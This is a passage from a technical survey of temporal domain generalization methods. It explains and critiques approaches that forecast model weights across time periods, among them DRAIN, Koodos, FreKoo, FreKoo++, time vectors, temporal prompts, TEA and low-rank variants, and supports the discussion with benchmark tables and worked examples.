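Each period has a limited number of examples, so the weights fitted to it differ somewhat from the best ones. Suppose that for a single weight this random error has standard deviation s, and that the best value moves by d each period in a straight line. With five past periods, the developer can average the five fitted values (roughly what pooled training does), reuse the last one, or fit a straight line to all five and extend it. The expected squared errors are:

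| Value used | One period ahead | Five periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 9d² + 0.2s² | 49d² + 0.2s² |
| Last value | d² + s² | 25d² + s² |
| Extended line | 1.1s² | 5.1s² |

One period ahead, the line is best if the weight moves by more than about a third of s per period. If the weight doesn't move, the line's squared error is more than five times the average's one period ahead and about 25 times the average's five periods ahead, because the line extends the noise. These figures favor the line because they assume that any drift is straight.

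### DRAIN

DRAIN, the method of Bai and colleagues, uses one network to generate the weights of another. The second network is an ordinary classifier, whose architecture stays the same throughout. The core of the generator is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Training goes through the periods in order, and for each period s it has five steps:

1. An encoder compresses the previous period's weights, ω_{s−1}, into a short vector.
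2. The LSTM combines this vector with its memory of earlier periods. It outputs an updated memory and a new short vector.
3. A decoder expands the new vector into a full set of weights, ω_s.
4. A *skip connection* adds a share λ of the weights from the previous τ periods, giving ω_s + λ(ω_{s−τ} + … + ω_{s−1}).
5. The classifier uses the resulting weights to predict the labels in D_s, and training adjusts the encoder, LSTM and decoder to reduce its loss.

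The sequence starts with random noise because the first period has no predecessor. After period T, the developer runs the generator once more to get weights for period T + 1.

With the skip connection, the decoder can continue the income weight's downward trend by repeating the same output. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 2, the weights 0.9 and 0.8 contribute 0.85 to the third period, so the decoder has to output −0.15 to reach 0.7. In the fourth period, 0.8 and 0.7 contribute 0.75, and an output of −0.15 gives 0.6. Without the skip connection, the decoder would have to output 0.6, a value it never produced in training. Bai and colleagues give a different reason for the skip connection. They say that long training on each new period makes the generator forget the earlier ones.

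They tested DRAIN with parts removed. The first two columns are error rates in percent, and the third is a mean absolute error.

| Version | Half-moons | Rotated digits | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the recurrent part | 22.4 | 19.5 | 11.0 |
| Without the skip connection | 7.1 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Full | 3.2 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

The LSTM matters less than the top row suggests. Removing it leaves no forecast, and Bai and colleagues note that the result is the pooled baseline. They did not try a simpler forecast in its place, such as a straight line through each weight's past values, so we can't tell from the ablation whether a recurrent network is necessary. The skip connection matters a lot. Without it, DRAIN does about as well as incremental fine-tuning on the digits (10.1%) and on house prices (9.7).

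The generator also has very little to learn from. On the half-moons, Bai and colleagues used a ten-layer LSTM, but the nine training periods contain only eight changes from one period to the next. The generator grows in proportion to the number of weights it must produce, so they suggest generating only the last few layers of larger classifiers.

### What DRAIN's theorems assume

Bai and colleagues prove that DRAIN has a smaller error on the next period than incremental fine-tuning, which has a smaller error than pooled training. They prove a similar ranking for the uncertainty of the predictions. Both results depend heavily on assumptions about the drift.

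The proof about errors starts with a generator that, before training, predicts no change on average. Training then moves it towards an ideal generator. The proof assumes that this ideal generator would turn ω_T into the best possible weights for period T + 1. In effect, it assumes that the rule behind the past changes also produces the next one. Under that assumption, a trained generator gets closer to the best weights than incremental fine-tuning, which keeps ω_T. To rank incremental fine-tuning above pooled training, the proof also assumes that the data move steadily in one direction, so that each period resembles the target more than the previous one does.

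The proof about uncertainty uses the fact that, in a Gaussian model, more data always reduce the variance of an estimate. This is true whether or not the trend continues, so the forecast can have low variance and still be wrong. The proof about pooled training rests on data from several periods being more spread out than data from one, but it does not account for the number of examples. Suppose two periods have 100 examples each, with variance 1 and means of 0 and 1. The pooled data have a variance of 1.25, but their average has a sampling variance of 0.005, half that of the last period's average.

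The ranking of DRAIN first, incremental fine-tuning second and pooled training third did not hold on every dataset Bai and colleagues tested. On the electricity data, incremental fine-tuning did worse than pooled training, and on the online news data, pooled training did best and DRAIN did worst.

### Koodos: weights that change in continuous time

DRAIN's generator takes one step per period, however long the period is. *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces Koodos, a method for data that arrive at irregular times. Koodos learns how fast the weights are changing at each moment, so it can predict them after a gap of any length.

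A differential equation for thousands of weights is hard to learn, so Koodos uses the Koopman idea to simplify it. An encoder turns the weights θ_j from time t_j into 32 new coordinates z_j. In these coordinates the movement follows a linear rule with a matrix K:

dz/dt = Kz, which gives z(t) = e^{K(t − t_j)} z_j

A decoder turns z(t) back into weights. To classify data from a future time, the developer starts from the nearest period with training data and moves z forward by the time elapsed since then.

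Training adjusts the classifiers for all the periods, the encoder, the decoder and K at once. The loss has five parts:

- The weights θ_i must classify the data from their own period well.
- Encoding and then decoding θ_i must give back nearly the same weights.
- Coordinates carried forward from an earlier period must match those of the later one.
- The weights decoded from these coordinates must match the later period's weights.
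- The decoded weights must also classify the later period's data well.

The last three parts cover every pairing of an earlier period with a later one. Koodos is therefore trained on long forecasts as well as short ones, whereas DRAIN is trained only to forecast the next step.

In an ablation on half-moons data sampled at irregular times, the full method had an error of 2.8%. Removing the last part of the loss raised the error to 27.4%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs. Learning the differential equation directly on the weights, without the encoder, gave an error of 37.2%, compared with 13.5% for pooled training. That version ran out of memory on two larger tasks.

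Cai and colleagues assume that P(Y|X) changes smoothly, so Koodos could not predict a sudden change, such as one caused by a new bankruptcy law. They also argue that smooth changes in the data imply smooth changes in the weights, but their proof requires a matrix of derivatives to be invertible, and for a large network it usually isn't.

### Reading the long-run behaviour from K

The matrix K determines how the forecasts behave in the long run. In certain directions, K only multiplies the coordinates by a number λ, called an *eigenvalue*, and movement in that direction follows e^{λt}. An eigenvalue can be complex, λ = σ + iω. The real part σ is a growth rate, so movement grows if σ is positive and fades if it is negative. The imaginary part ω is the speed of an oscillation. Seasonal change would need σ = 0, so that the cycle neither grows nor fades.

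Koodos predicted well throughout the half-moons test, which covered about 15 units of time. But Cai and colleagues found eigenvalues with positive real parts in the matrix it had learned, so they expected it to fail eventually. When they extended the forecast to 35 units, the weights left the spiral path they should have followed.

They fixed this by requiring K to have the form B − Bᵀ, which forces every σ to be exactly zero. The forecasts then stayed accurate for 85 units. This worked because they knew that the half-moons turn at a constant rate and return to the same position every 20 units, whereas a bank rarely knows anything so definite about its borrowers.

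This analysis applies directly only to the half-moons. For the other five data sets, Cai and colleagues replaced the single matrix with two layers and a nonlinear step between them, and that combination has no eigenvalues in the usual sense.

Hoover, James and colleagues (2026) also apply Koopman operators to parameter trajectories, in *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)*.

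### FreKoo: extending the slow part and smoothing the fast part

A trajectory contains noise as well as drift, and a forecast that extends both can do worse than no forecast. FreKoo, which *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization* introduced in 2025, tries to separate them by frequency. The idea is that trends and seasons change the weights slowly, while noise makes them jump from one period to the next. The method works on evenly spaced periods:

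1. A Fourier transform writes each weight's past values as a sum of waves. With T periods there are ⌊T/2⌋ + 1 frequencies, from a constant up to a wave that switches direction every period.
2. FreKoo averages the strength of each frequency over all the weights and keeps a fixed share τ of the frequencies, starting with the strongest. These waves add up to the "slow" part, and the remaining waves form the "fast" part.
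3. An encoder converts the slow part into new coordinates, and a matrix K moves them one step forward.
4. A second encoder converts the fast part. FreKoo does not extend this part, and a penalty discourages it from changing much between periods.
5. A decoder turns the sum of the two codes into the next period's weights.

The names are slightly misleading because FreKoo selects the strongest waves, not the slowest, so a strong cycle that repeats every two periods would count as slow.

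The split into slow and fast parts is also crude when the history is short. Suppose a weight has been 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Four periods give three frequencies, and dropping the weakest leaves a slow part of 0.85, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.65. The fast part is then 0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.05. The steady decline has become two flat steps plus an oscillation, because the Fourier transform treats the four values as one cycle of a repeating pattern, which includes a jump from 0.6 back to 0.9. In the experiments, keeping more of the frequencies helped on the half-moons, where the drift is regular, while an intermediate share worked best on the appliance data, which have eight training periods and therefore only five frequencies.

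An ablation suggests that both the linear step and the split matter. The first two columns are error rates in percent, and the third is a mean absolute error.

| Version | Half-moons | Electricity | Appliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| Without smoothing of the fast part | 2.3 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Without the frequency split | 2.6 | 14.2 | 5.2 |
| Without the Koopman step | 15.3 | 28.9 | 9.4 |

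Without the Koopman step, FreKoo does slightly worse than last-domain training on all three tasks. The frequency split helps most on electricity, where there are 29 training periods and demand follows daily and seasonal patterns.

Another experiment tested whether FreKoo can handle drift that reverses. The half-moons turned through ten positions, back to the first, and then through the same cycle again, over 37 periods. FreKoo had a clearly lower error in the last period than gradient interpolation, DRAIN or Koodos. But before that period the moons had already been turning back for eight steps, so continuing the latest movement would also have given the right answer. A test on the period just after a turning point would have been harder and more informative.

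FreKoo guarantees a limit on initial errors in the slow part when K has a full set of eigenvectors and the size of its largest eigenvalue, ρ, is below 1. After h steps, such an error is at most a constant times ρ^h times its original size. But the forecast also shrinks, and a cycle with an eigenvalue of size 0.95 loses 40% of its strength in ten steps. A lasting seasonal cycle needs an eigenvalue of size 1, and then errors don't shrink either. The guarantee also takes K as given, so it doesn't cover errors in K.

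### FreKoo++: a sum of growing, fading and oscillating modes

The Fourier transform needs evenly spaced periods, and the developer has to choose τ by hand. In August 2026, Yu and colleagues removed both restrictions with FreKoo++. An encoder converts the weights into a short code z, and the method models the whole history of this code as one formula:

z(t) = Re Σ_k a_k e^{λ_k t}, with λ_k = σ_k + iω_k

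Each term of the sum is a *mode*. The amplitude a_k sets its size and starting point, σ_k sets its growth or decay, and ω_k sets its speed of oscillation. "Re" means the real part, so a mode with a real amplitude equals a_k e^{σ_k t} cos(ω_k t). A mode with ω_k = 0 is a smooth trend. The developer can put any date into the formula, so the dates need not be evenly spaced, and a forecast for a distant date takes no more computation than one for tomorrow.

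FreKoo++ then decides how much of each mode to extend into the future, using a weight between 0 and 1:

w_k = S(−κ_f (|ω_k| − f_0)) × S(−κ_d (−σ_k − d_0))

S is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight w_k is close to 1 for modes that oscillate and fade slowly. Training sets the two thresholds, f_0 and d_0, while κ_f and κ_d control how sharp they are. To forecast, FreKoo++ extends the share w_k of each mode to the future date and holds the remaining share at its value on the last training date. During training, it predicts each period's code from the previous one in the same way.

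FreKoo++ uses two penalties. The first applies to extended modes with a positive σ_k, which would otherwise grow without limit. The second reduces the amplitudes of the modes that FreKoo++ does not extend and pushes the weights w_k towards 0 or 1.

Yu and colleagues tested several variants on irregularly timed half-moons, where the full method had an error of 1.3%. The error was 2.5% without the growth penalty, and 6.7% either without the other penalty or with a hard cut-off in place of the smooth weights. Fixing every σ_k at zero raised it to 9.7%. This is surprising, because the half-moons turn at a constant rate, and the same restriction made Koodos more reliable over long horizons. Perhaps the trained weights don't follow the rotation exactly, and FreKoo++ needs some fading modes to describe the difference.

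### How an error in one mode grows

Suppose a single mode of size 1 sets the direction of the turning boundary from the earlier example. The true boundary turns by 18 degrees per period, so σ = 0 and ω = 18 degrees. The estimated mode is exactly right on the last training date, but its eigenvalue is slightly wrong. The table shows the distance between the true and forecast modes for three errors in the eigenvalue. The third column shows how many cases the classifier gets wrong if the boundary turns by 19 degrees per period instead of 18.

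| Periods ahead | ω is 19° instead of 18° | Cases misclassified as a result | σ is 0.02 instead of 0 | σ is −0.02 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 2.8% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 8.3% | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 28% | 1.72 | 0.63 |

One period ahead, all three mistakes have almost no noticeable effect. The forecast error from a wrong speed grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. The error from false growth compounds, while the error from false decay can never exceed 1, the size of the mode. This is a good reason to penalise growth but not decay.

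Yu and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure. Let h be the time from the last training date to the target date, b_k the true size of mode k on the last training date, and b̂_k and λ̂_k the estimates. The error in the extended part of the code is at most

Σ_k ‖b̂_k − b_k‖ e^{ρ̂_k h} + B Σ_k |λ̂_k − λ_k| h e^{ρ_k h}

Here B is the largest of the true sizes, ρ̂_k is the estimated growth rate or zero, whichever is larger, and ρ_k is the largest of the true rate, the estimated rate and zero. If no mode grows, both exponentials equal 1 and the bound becomes

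ε_b + B h ε_λ

where ε_b is the total error in the sizes and ε_λ the total error in the eigenvalues. In the example with 19 degrees, ε_b is zero and ε_λ is one degree, or 0.0175 radians. The bound after 15 periods is 15 × 0.0175 = 0.26, which matches the table.

The extra loss on future data is at most L times the sum of this error and the error in the part that FreKoo++ keeps fixed. L measures how sensitive the decoder, the classifier and the loss are to small changes. Yu and colleagues don't estimate L, so the bound shows how the extra loss can grow with these errors but not how large it will be.

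The bound also assumes that the best future weights follow a sum of such modes, plus a remainder of limited size. A change in the law would be part of that remainder and could make it large. The bound doesn't guarantee that the developer can estimate the eigenvalues well. A bank's six years of data would cover only part of a ten-year credit cycle, and many values of ω would fit that part about equally well.

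### Seven data sets, one step ahead

Yu and colleagues compare these methods on the seven common data sets. The first five rows show error rates in percent, and the last two show mean absolute errors.

| Data set | Pooled | Gradient interpolation | DRAIN | Koodos | FreKoo | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 22.4 ± 4.6 | 3.5 ± 1.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 1.3 ± 0.4 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 0.8 |
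| Rotated digits | 18.6 ± 4.0 | 7.7 ± 1.3 | 7.5 ± 1.1 | 7.0 ± 0.3 | 6.9 ± 0.7 | 5.5 ± 0.7 |
| Online news | 33.8 ± 0.6 | 36.4 ± 0.8 | 38.3 ± 1.2 | 33.5 ± 0.4 | 32.3 ± 0.3 | 31.1 ± 0.2 |
| Shuttle | 0.77 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.26 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.19 ± 0.01 |
| Electricity | 23.0 ± 3.1 | 16.9 ± 0.7 | 12.7 ± 0.8 | – | 9.2 ± 0.7 | 10.1 ± 1.0 |
| House prices | 11.0 ± 0.36 | 9.6 ± 0.02 | 9.3 ± 0.14 | 8.8 ± 0.19 | 9.0 ± 0.11 | 9.3 ± 0.10 |
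| Appliances | 10.2 ± 1.1 | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 6.4 ± 0.4 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 3.9 ± 0.0 |

On six of the seven data sets, every forecasting method with a result beats pooled training, often by a wide margin. The newest methods differ much less from one another. FreKoo++ improves on FreKoo in five rows, but on the half-moons, shuttle and appliances the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. The ± figures also exclude the uncertainty from having only one test period per data set.

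The exception is online news, where pooled training beats DRAIN by 4.5 points and even last-domain training, at 36.0%, does better than DRAIN. Drift is weak in this data set, and DRAIN's generator has only four changes to learn from, so it may be fitting noise as if it were a trend, as with the extended line in the earlier example.

FreKoo and FreKoo++ beat pooled training on online news by 1.5 and 2.7 points. Their smoothing might explain the gains, since it limits how much noise they extrapolate. None of the ablations covers this data set, so the gains could also come from another difference in the models or their training.

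Most of the results for the older methods are the same as those in Bai and colleagues' paper. One of them, 36.4% for gradient interpolation on online news, is higher than what Nasery and colleagues reported.

Forecasting the weights has no clear advantage over forecasting the data. On the electricity dataset, CODA and CTOT had errors between those of FreKoo and DRAIN, and on the appliances dataset, CODA did slightly better than Koodos. Yu and colleagues' comparison includes neither CODA nor CTOT.

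### Irregular times and longer horizons

Cai and colleagues built six data sets with irregular gaps between periods. They trained on the first 70% of the periods and tested on the rest, so most forecasts reach well beyond one step. For the half-moons and digits data sets, they drew 50 random times between 0 and 50 and rotated the data by 18 degrees per unit of time. The other four data sets involve predicting a student's sex from a school portrait, flu activity from tweets, a cyclone's wind speed from satellite images, and house prices. Yu and colleagues later added FreKoo++.

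The first three columns are error rates in percent. The flu task is scored by AUC, where higher is better. The last two columns are mean absolute errors. "DRAIN-Δt" is a variant Cai and colleagues built to account for the length of each gap.

| Method | Half-moons | Digits | Portraits | Flu (AUC) | Cyclones | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 13.5 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 0.54 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
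| Last-domain | 55.7 | 74.2 | 11.3 | 0.54 | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| DRAIN | 53.2 | 59.1 | 10.5 | 0.57 | 23.6 | 9.8 |
| DRAIN-Δt | 46.2 | 57.2 | 11.0 | 0.59 | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| Koodos | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.71 | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| FreKoo++ | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 0.72 | 16.0 | 8.8 |

DRAIN's error on the half-moons rose from 3.2% in the one-step test to 53.2% here, about as bad as guessing. Much of the increase comes from how Cai and colleagues used DRAIN. It predicts one step ahead, so they treated all the future periods as one and used the same forecast throughout, while the moons turned by up to about 270 degrees after the end of training. In the simple example of the turning boundary, a classifier that stays fixed during such a turn is wrong on 58% of cases on average. DRAIN's error is close to this, and close to that of last-domain training. We can learn very little from it about how good DRAIN's forecast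 was for the first few periods.

DRAIN-Δt is a fairer test because it makes a separate forecast for each date, but its error is still 46.2%. Cai and colleagues observed that its decision boundary seemed to stop changing after a few steps, probably because DRAIN is trained only to predict the next period.

A one-step test can hide this kind of weakness for two reasons. First, the latest classifier is already a good starting point. On the regular half-moons it is only 18 degrees behind, so a method needs to get just one small correction right. Second, a small mistake in the rule of movement, such as turning the boundary by 19 degrees instead of 18, is hard to tell from noise over one step. A recurrent method may also do worse on later steps because it takes its own forecasts as input, and these can differ from its training inputs.

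The training of Koodos and FreKoo++ exposes such mistakes. Koodos is trained to forecast from each period to every later one. FreKoo++ fits one formula to the whole history, so an error of one degree per unit of time grows to 35 degrees over 35 units, which is easy to detect. Small errors still remain. Yu and colleagues report that Koodos's error on the half-moons reached 5.3% around time 44, while FreKoo++'s error did not increase.

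Pooled training does surprisingly well on both rotating data sets, given that it ignores time. By time 35 the data have gone through one and three quarter turns, so the training set contains every angle that appears in the test. For the digits, pooling is then like training on a large collection of images rotated in all directions, and it comes within three points of FreKoo++. For the half-moons, the pooled classifier may be using each point's distance from the centre of rotation, which doesn't change as the moons turn.

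The same overlap makes the task easier for the forecasting methods, because they were trained on a full cycle and only need to continue it. In the one-step test, by contrast, the moons move to an angle that never occurred in training. The two tests therefore measure different abilities, and neither includes a long forecast into entirely new conditions.

The gains on the other four data sets are smaller or harder to interpret. Compared with pooled training, FreKoo++ reduces the error on portraits from 8.6% to 5.4% and on cyclones by about a seventh. DRAIN does worse than pooled training on both. On house prices, DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo++ all halve the error. But DRAIN does so with one fixed forecast for the whole test, and in the regular version of the data it only reduced the error from 11.0 with pooled training to 9.3. Part of the improvement on house prices probably comes from something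 other than following the drift, such as a difference in the models or their inputs.

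## Adapting large pretrained models along a time trend

DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo forecast all the weights of a classifier, which is practical when the classifier is small. Many classifiers now start from a pretrained model with tens of millions to billions of parameters, and a forecasting network has to be much larger than the model whose weights it predicts. If the forecasting network's first layer has 1,024 units, each connected to every weight of the classifier, that layer alone has 1,024 times as many parameters as the classifier.

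Developers already have a cheaper way to adjust a large model, called *low-rank adaptation* or LoRA. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it:

W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix. When the rank r is small, such as 8, B and A have far fewer entries than W. These corrections make up the model's *adapter*.

One could therefore apply the earlier methods to the adapter alone. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Manifold-Aware Temporal Domain Generalization for Large Language Models*, using DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model, on the rotating half-moons. The adapter and the small input and output layers together had 225,026 parameters.

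| Method | Trainable parameters | Multiple of the plain adapter | Training time | Error on future periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 225,026 | 1 | 10 s | 18.5% |
| DRAIN | 115.6 million | 514 | 165 s | 21.4% |
| Koodos | 465.7 million | 2,069 | 580 s | 11.9% |
| FreKoo | 696.7 million | 3,096 | 150 s | 11.8% |

Almost all of the extra parameters are in the layers that take the adapter's weights as input or produce them as output. In Koodos, the encoder's first layer has 225,026 × 1,024 weights, or about 230 million, and the decoder's last layer is the same size. FreKoo has two encoders and a decoder, so it needs three such layers. LLaMA-3, a language model, has 8 billion parameters, and its adapter has 4.7 million. With the same design, Koodos would need almost 10 billion parameters to generate that adapter, more than the language model has. In these tests, Koodos and FreKoo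 ran out of memory on every pretrained model with 300 million parameters or more.

### Time vectors

A developer can avoid training a forecasting network by doing arithmetic on models fine-tuned at different dates. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith define a *time vector* as the difference between a model fine-tuned on period t and the pretrained model it started from:

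τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

"Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models" studies T5 models fine-tuned on single years of news and tweets. It computes a "time vector" for each year by subtracting the pretrained model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights. Vectors from neighbouring years were more alike than vectors from distant years, and the more two years' vectors differed, the worse the model from one year did on text from the other. Models fine-tuned on single months of news also did relatively well on the same month in other years, so the weights seem to contain a seasonal pattern as well as a long-term trend.

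Mixing two time vectors gives a model for the years in between:

α τ_j + (1 − α) τ_k, with α between 0 and 1

To predict a politician's party from a tweet, Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 3-billion-parameter T5 on tweets from 2015 and another on tweets from 2020, then tested them on the years in between. The two models had average F1 scores of 68.9 and 69.7. An equal mixture of the two scored 77.7, and models fine-tuned on the test years themselves scored 83.4. On news summaries, an equal mixture was hardly better than the older model alone. Mixing is useful for filling a gap in old data, but there is no later model to mix in when the target is next year.

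For future years, Nylund and colleagues combine a classifier from the past with two language models. Suppose a developer has labelled tweets from 2015 and wants a classifier for 2020:

1. Fine-tune a classifier on the labelled tweets from 2015, which gives τ_2015.
2. Fine-tune one language model on unlabelled tweets from 2015 and another on unlabelled tweets from 2020, which gives τ^LM_2015 and τ^LM_2020.
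3. Add the difference between the language models to the classifier:

τ_2020 ≈ α_1 τ_2015 + α_2 τ^LM_2020 − α_3 τ^LM_2015

The idea is that the difference between the language models represents how the language of tweets changed, and that the classifier's weights should change in the same way. The method requires text from 2020, so it is a form of domain adaptation.

The reported gains also depend on labels from the target years. Nylund and colleagues tried all 324 combinations of nine values of α_1 and six values each of α_2 and α_3, and reported the best result on each target year. They found that changing only α_1 often helped, even though this uses no information about the target year. Since the values they tried included α_1 = 1, which leaves the classifier unchanged, the best result from this search could not be worse than the original. Some of the improvement may therefore come from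 using the test labels to choose among many models. Even so, the full method gave the smallest T5 no improvement on the party task, and it made the middle-sized one worse on 2016 and 2017.

Averaging the time vectors of all the years did not produce a good general model. On the party task, the smallest T5 scored 60.8 with a plain average, 71.0 when fine-tuned on the best single year, and 78.5 when fine-tuned on all years together.

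### Temporal prompts

A developer can also leave every weight of the network alone and change what it receives as input. A *prompt*, in this sense, is a short list of trained numbers placed in front of each input, which the network processes as if they were extra words. Hosseini, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization*, forecast the prompt for the next period. Their method takes labelled examples from periods 1 to T:

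1. Train a transformer on all the periods together, then freeze it.
2. For each period t, learn a prompt P_t that makes the frozen network as accurate as possible on that period.
3. Train a small second transformer to produce a prompt for each period from the prompts of the periods before it. At the same time, learn one general prompt that is the same for every period.
4. Give the second transformer P_1 to P_T to get a prompt for period T + 1. Put this and the general prompt in front of each new case.

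The table compares the results with those of DRAIN and ATTEMPT, a method that combines learned prompts but does not model drift. The first three rows show error rates in percent, and the last two show mean absolute errors.

| Task | Pooled transformer | ATTEMPT | Temporal prompts | DRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 25.2 | 21.1 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Online news | 33.6 | 34.1 | 32.7 | 38.3 |
| Electricity | 22.5 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 12.7 |
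| House prices | 11.8 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Appliances | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |

Temporal prompts beat DRAIN on all four real data sets, but DRAIN generates a different kind of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting. On the appliance data, the pooled transformer beats DRAIN without using time. The comparison with ATTEMPT is closer to a test of forecasting. Temporal prompts do much better than ATTEMPT on the half-moons and modestly better on electricity, but on house prices and appliances the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

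On cryptocurrency prices, the method had 94,000 parameters, while versions of DRAIN had between 8 million and 254 million. Its errors were lower than those of the largest DRAIN in two of the three test months and slightly higher in the third.

The frozen network in the cryptocurrency test was tiny, and Hosseini and colleagues trained it on the same past data. Yao, Cai and colleagues later tried temporal prompts on large pretrained models, using a prompt the size of a single word's representation. On the half-moons, the error was 25.9% with DistilBERT and 23.4% with LLaMA-3, both worse than pooled training. On rotated digits, the prompts improved on pooled training by only about one point. A single prompt may not change a frozen network's output enough when the decision boundary has to rotate.

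### Temporal Experts Averaging

The failure of averaged time vectors doesn't mean that averaging weights can't work. The yearly T5 models had each seen only one year of data, and they may have been too far apart. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, begin with a model that has seen all the past data and keep the yearly versions close to it. Their method, TEA, works as follows:

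1. Train a base model θ_base on all past periods together.
2. Fine-tune it on one period at a time, from the latest back to the earliest, and save an expert θ_i for each period. Synaptic Intelligence, the method mentioned earlier that protects important parameters, limits how far the weights can move.
3. Subtract θ_base from each expert and find the few directions in which these differences vary most, called *principal components*. Each expert becomes a point with one coordinate per direction, at most ten in most of the experiments.
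4. Use ARIMA, a standard time-series model, to forecast each coordinate at the future date.
5. Measure the distance d_i from each expert to the forecast point, and average the experts' full weights so that closer experts count more:

θ = Σ_i α_i θ_i, with α_i proportional to (d_max − d_i)^q

Here d_max is the largest of the distances, and a higher q concentrates the average on the closest experts.

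The forecast only determines how much each expert counts in the average. Suppose the bank's weight on income was 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the past three years, and the forecast is 0.6. The experts' weights are then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 away from the forecast. With q = 1, the experts get shares of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the averaged weight is 0.73. With q = 5, it is 0.70. Because the shares are never negative and add up to 1, the result always lies within the range of the experts' weights, so TEA uses a trend to interpolate between experts and can't continue it past the latest one.

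Liu and colleagues justify this with a formula for the expected squared error on future data. Let b_i be expert i's bias, meaning its average error on the future; v_i its variance, meaning how much its predictions change between training runs; and c_ij the covariance of two experts' random errors. The expected error is the average over future cases of

(Σ_i α_i b_i)² + Σ_i α_i² v_i + Σ_{i≠j} α_i α_j c_ij

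plus a term that grows with the squared distance between the experts. The last term is there because averaging weights has nearly the same effect as averaging predictions only when the networks are close together. The covariance term favours experts that make different mistakes, so the experts should have similar weights but behave differently.

The other two terms, variance and bias, pull the shares in opposite directions. If the experts all have the same variance, equal shares minimise the combined variance. If nothing is known about how their biases are related, the safest way to limit the combined bias is to give all the weight to the expert with the smallest bias. Liu and colleagues assume that experts closer to the future generally have smaller biases.

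For example, suppose the quantity to be predicted moves by 0.1 each period, so the latest expert has a bias of 0.1 and the one before it a bias of 0.2. Each has a variance of 0.02, and their random errors are independent.

| Share of older expert | Share of latest expert | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0300 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0225 | 0.0100 | 0.0325 |
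| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0144 | 0.0136 | 0.0280 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |

The best average gives the latest expert 80% of the weight. The last row is a straight-line extrapolation, which removes the bias but amplifies the noise, as in the previous section. With a variance of 0.001 instead of 0.02, extrapolation would be the best of the four, so TEA's restriction to averages helps only when the experts are noisy. Madaan and colleagues compared averaging and extrapolation directly, and their results are in the next section.

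Liu and colleagues tested TEA on seven data sets: school portraits, rotated digits, satellite images, news headlines, arXiv papers, and two collections of dated photographs called CLEAR-10 and CLEAR-100. The table shows average accuracy across all future periods and data sets.

| Model | Future accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 72.7% |
| One expert chosen at random | 71.1% |
| The latest expert alone | 74.1% |
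| All experts, equal shares | 74.6% |
| TEA | 75.8% |

Almost half of TEA's 3.1-point gain comes from fine-tuning the pooled model and keeping the latest expert, which requires neither averaging across periods nor a forecast. TEA's forecast shares add 1.2 points over equal shares. To check that the shares matter, Liu and colleagues reversed them so that the experts furthest from the forecast counted most, and accuracy fell to 70.1%. This confirms that recent experts are better, but it doesn't show that the forecast is necessary. A simple rule that halves an expert's share for each period of age might do as well.

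On the portraits, TEA was 96.0% accurate with the past periods in their true order and 95.5% with them shuffled, compared with 88.5% for pooled training, so TEA kept nearly all of its gain when the order was wrong. The order mattered more on satellite images, where shuffling reduced TEA's gain over pooled training from 2.7 points to 1.1.

The improvement of up to 69% over earlier methods reported in the abstract comes from CLEAR-100, where TEA was 67.0% accurate and LSSAE, the autoencoder method of Qin and colleagues, was 39.4% accurate. An ordinary classifier trained on the pooled data was 63.2% accurate on CLEAR-100, less than four percentage points below TEA.

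TEA adds little training time. Its training time averaged 1.33 times that of pooled training, and most of that increase came from tasks that take only minutes. On the arXiv papers, the largest data set, TEA took 8.6 hours, compared with 7.9 for pooled training. Liu and colleagues also adapted TEA for developers who can't keep all their old data. This version averaged 72.5%, compared with 71.8% for EvoS, but it stored a tenth of the old examples.

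### LoTiC: one small moving part

TEA saves a full set of weights for each period and then averages them. Yao, Cai and colleagues instead look for the smallest part of the adapter that needs to change. They first called their method MaT-LoRA and later LoTiC.

If a developer trained a separate LoRA adapter for each period, the correction to one weight matrix in period t would be

ΔW_t = B_t A_t

Every column of ΔW_t is a combination of the r columns of B_t, and every row is a combination of the r rows of A_t. Now suppose that the columns of all the B_t can be built from the columns of one shared matrix B, and the rows of all the A_t from the rows of one shared matrix A. There are then small matrices C_t and D_t such that

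B_t = B C_t and A_t = D_t A

Substituting these into the correction gives

ΔW_t = B C_t D_t A = B F_t A, with F_t = C_t D_t

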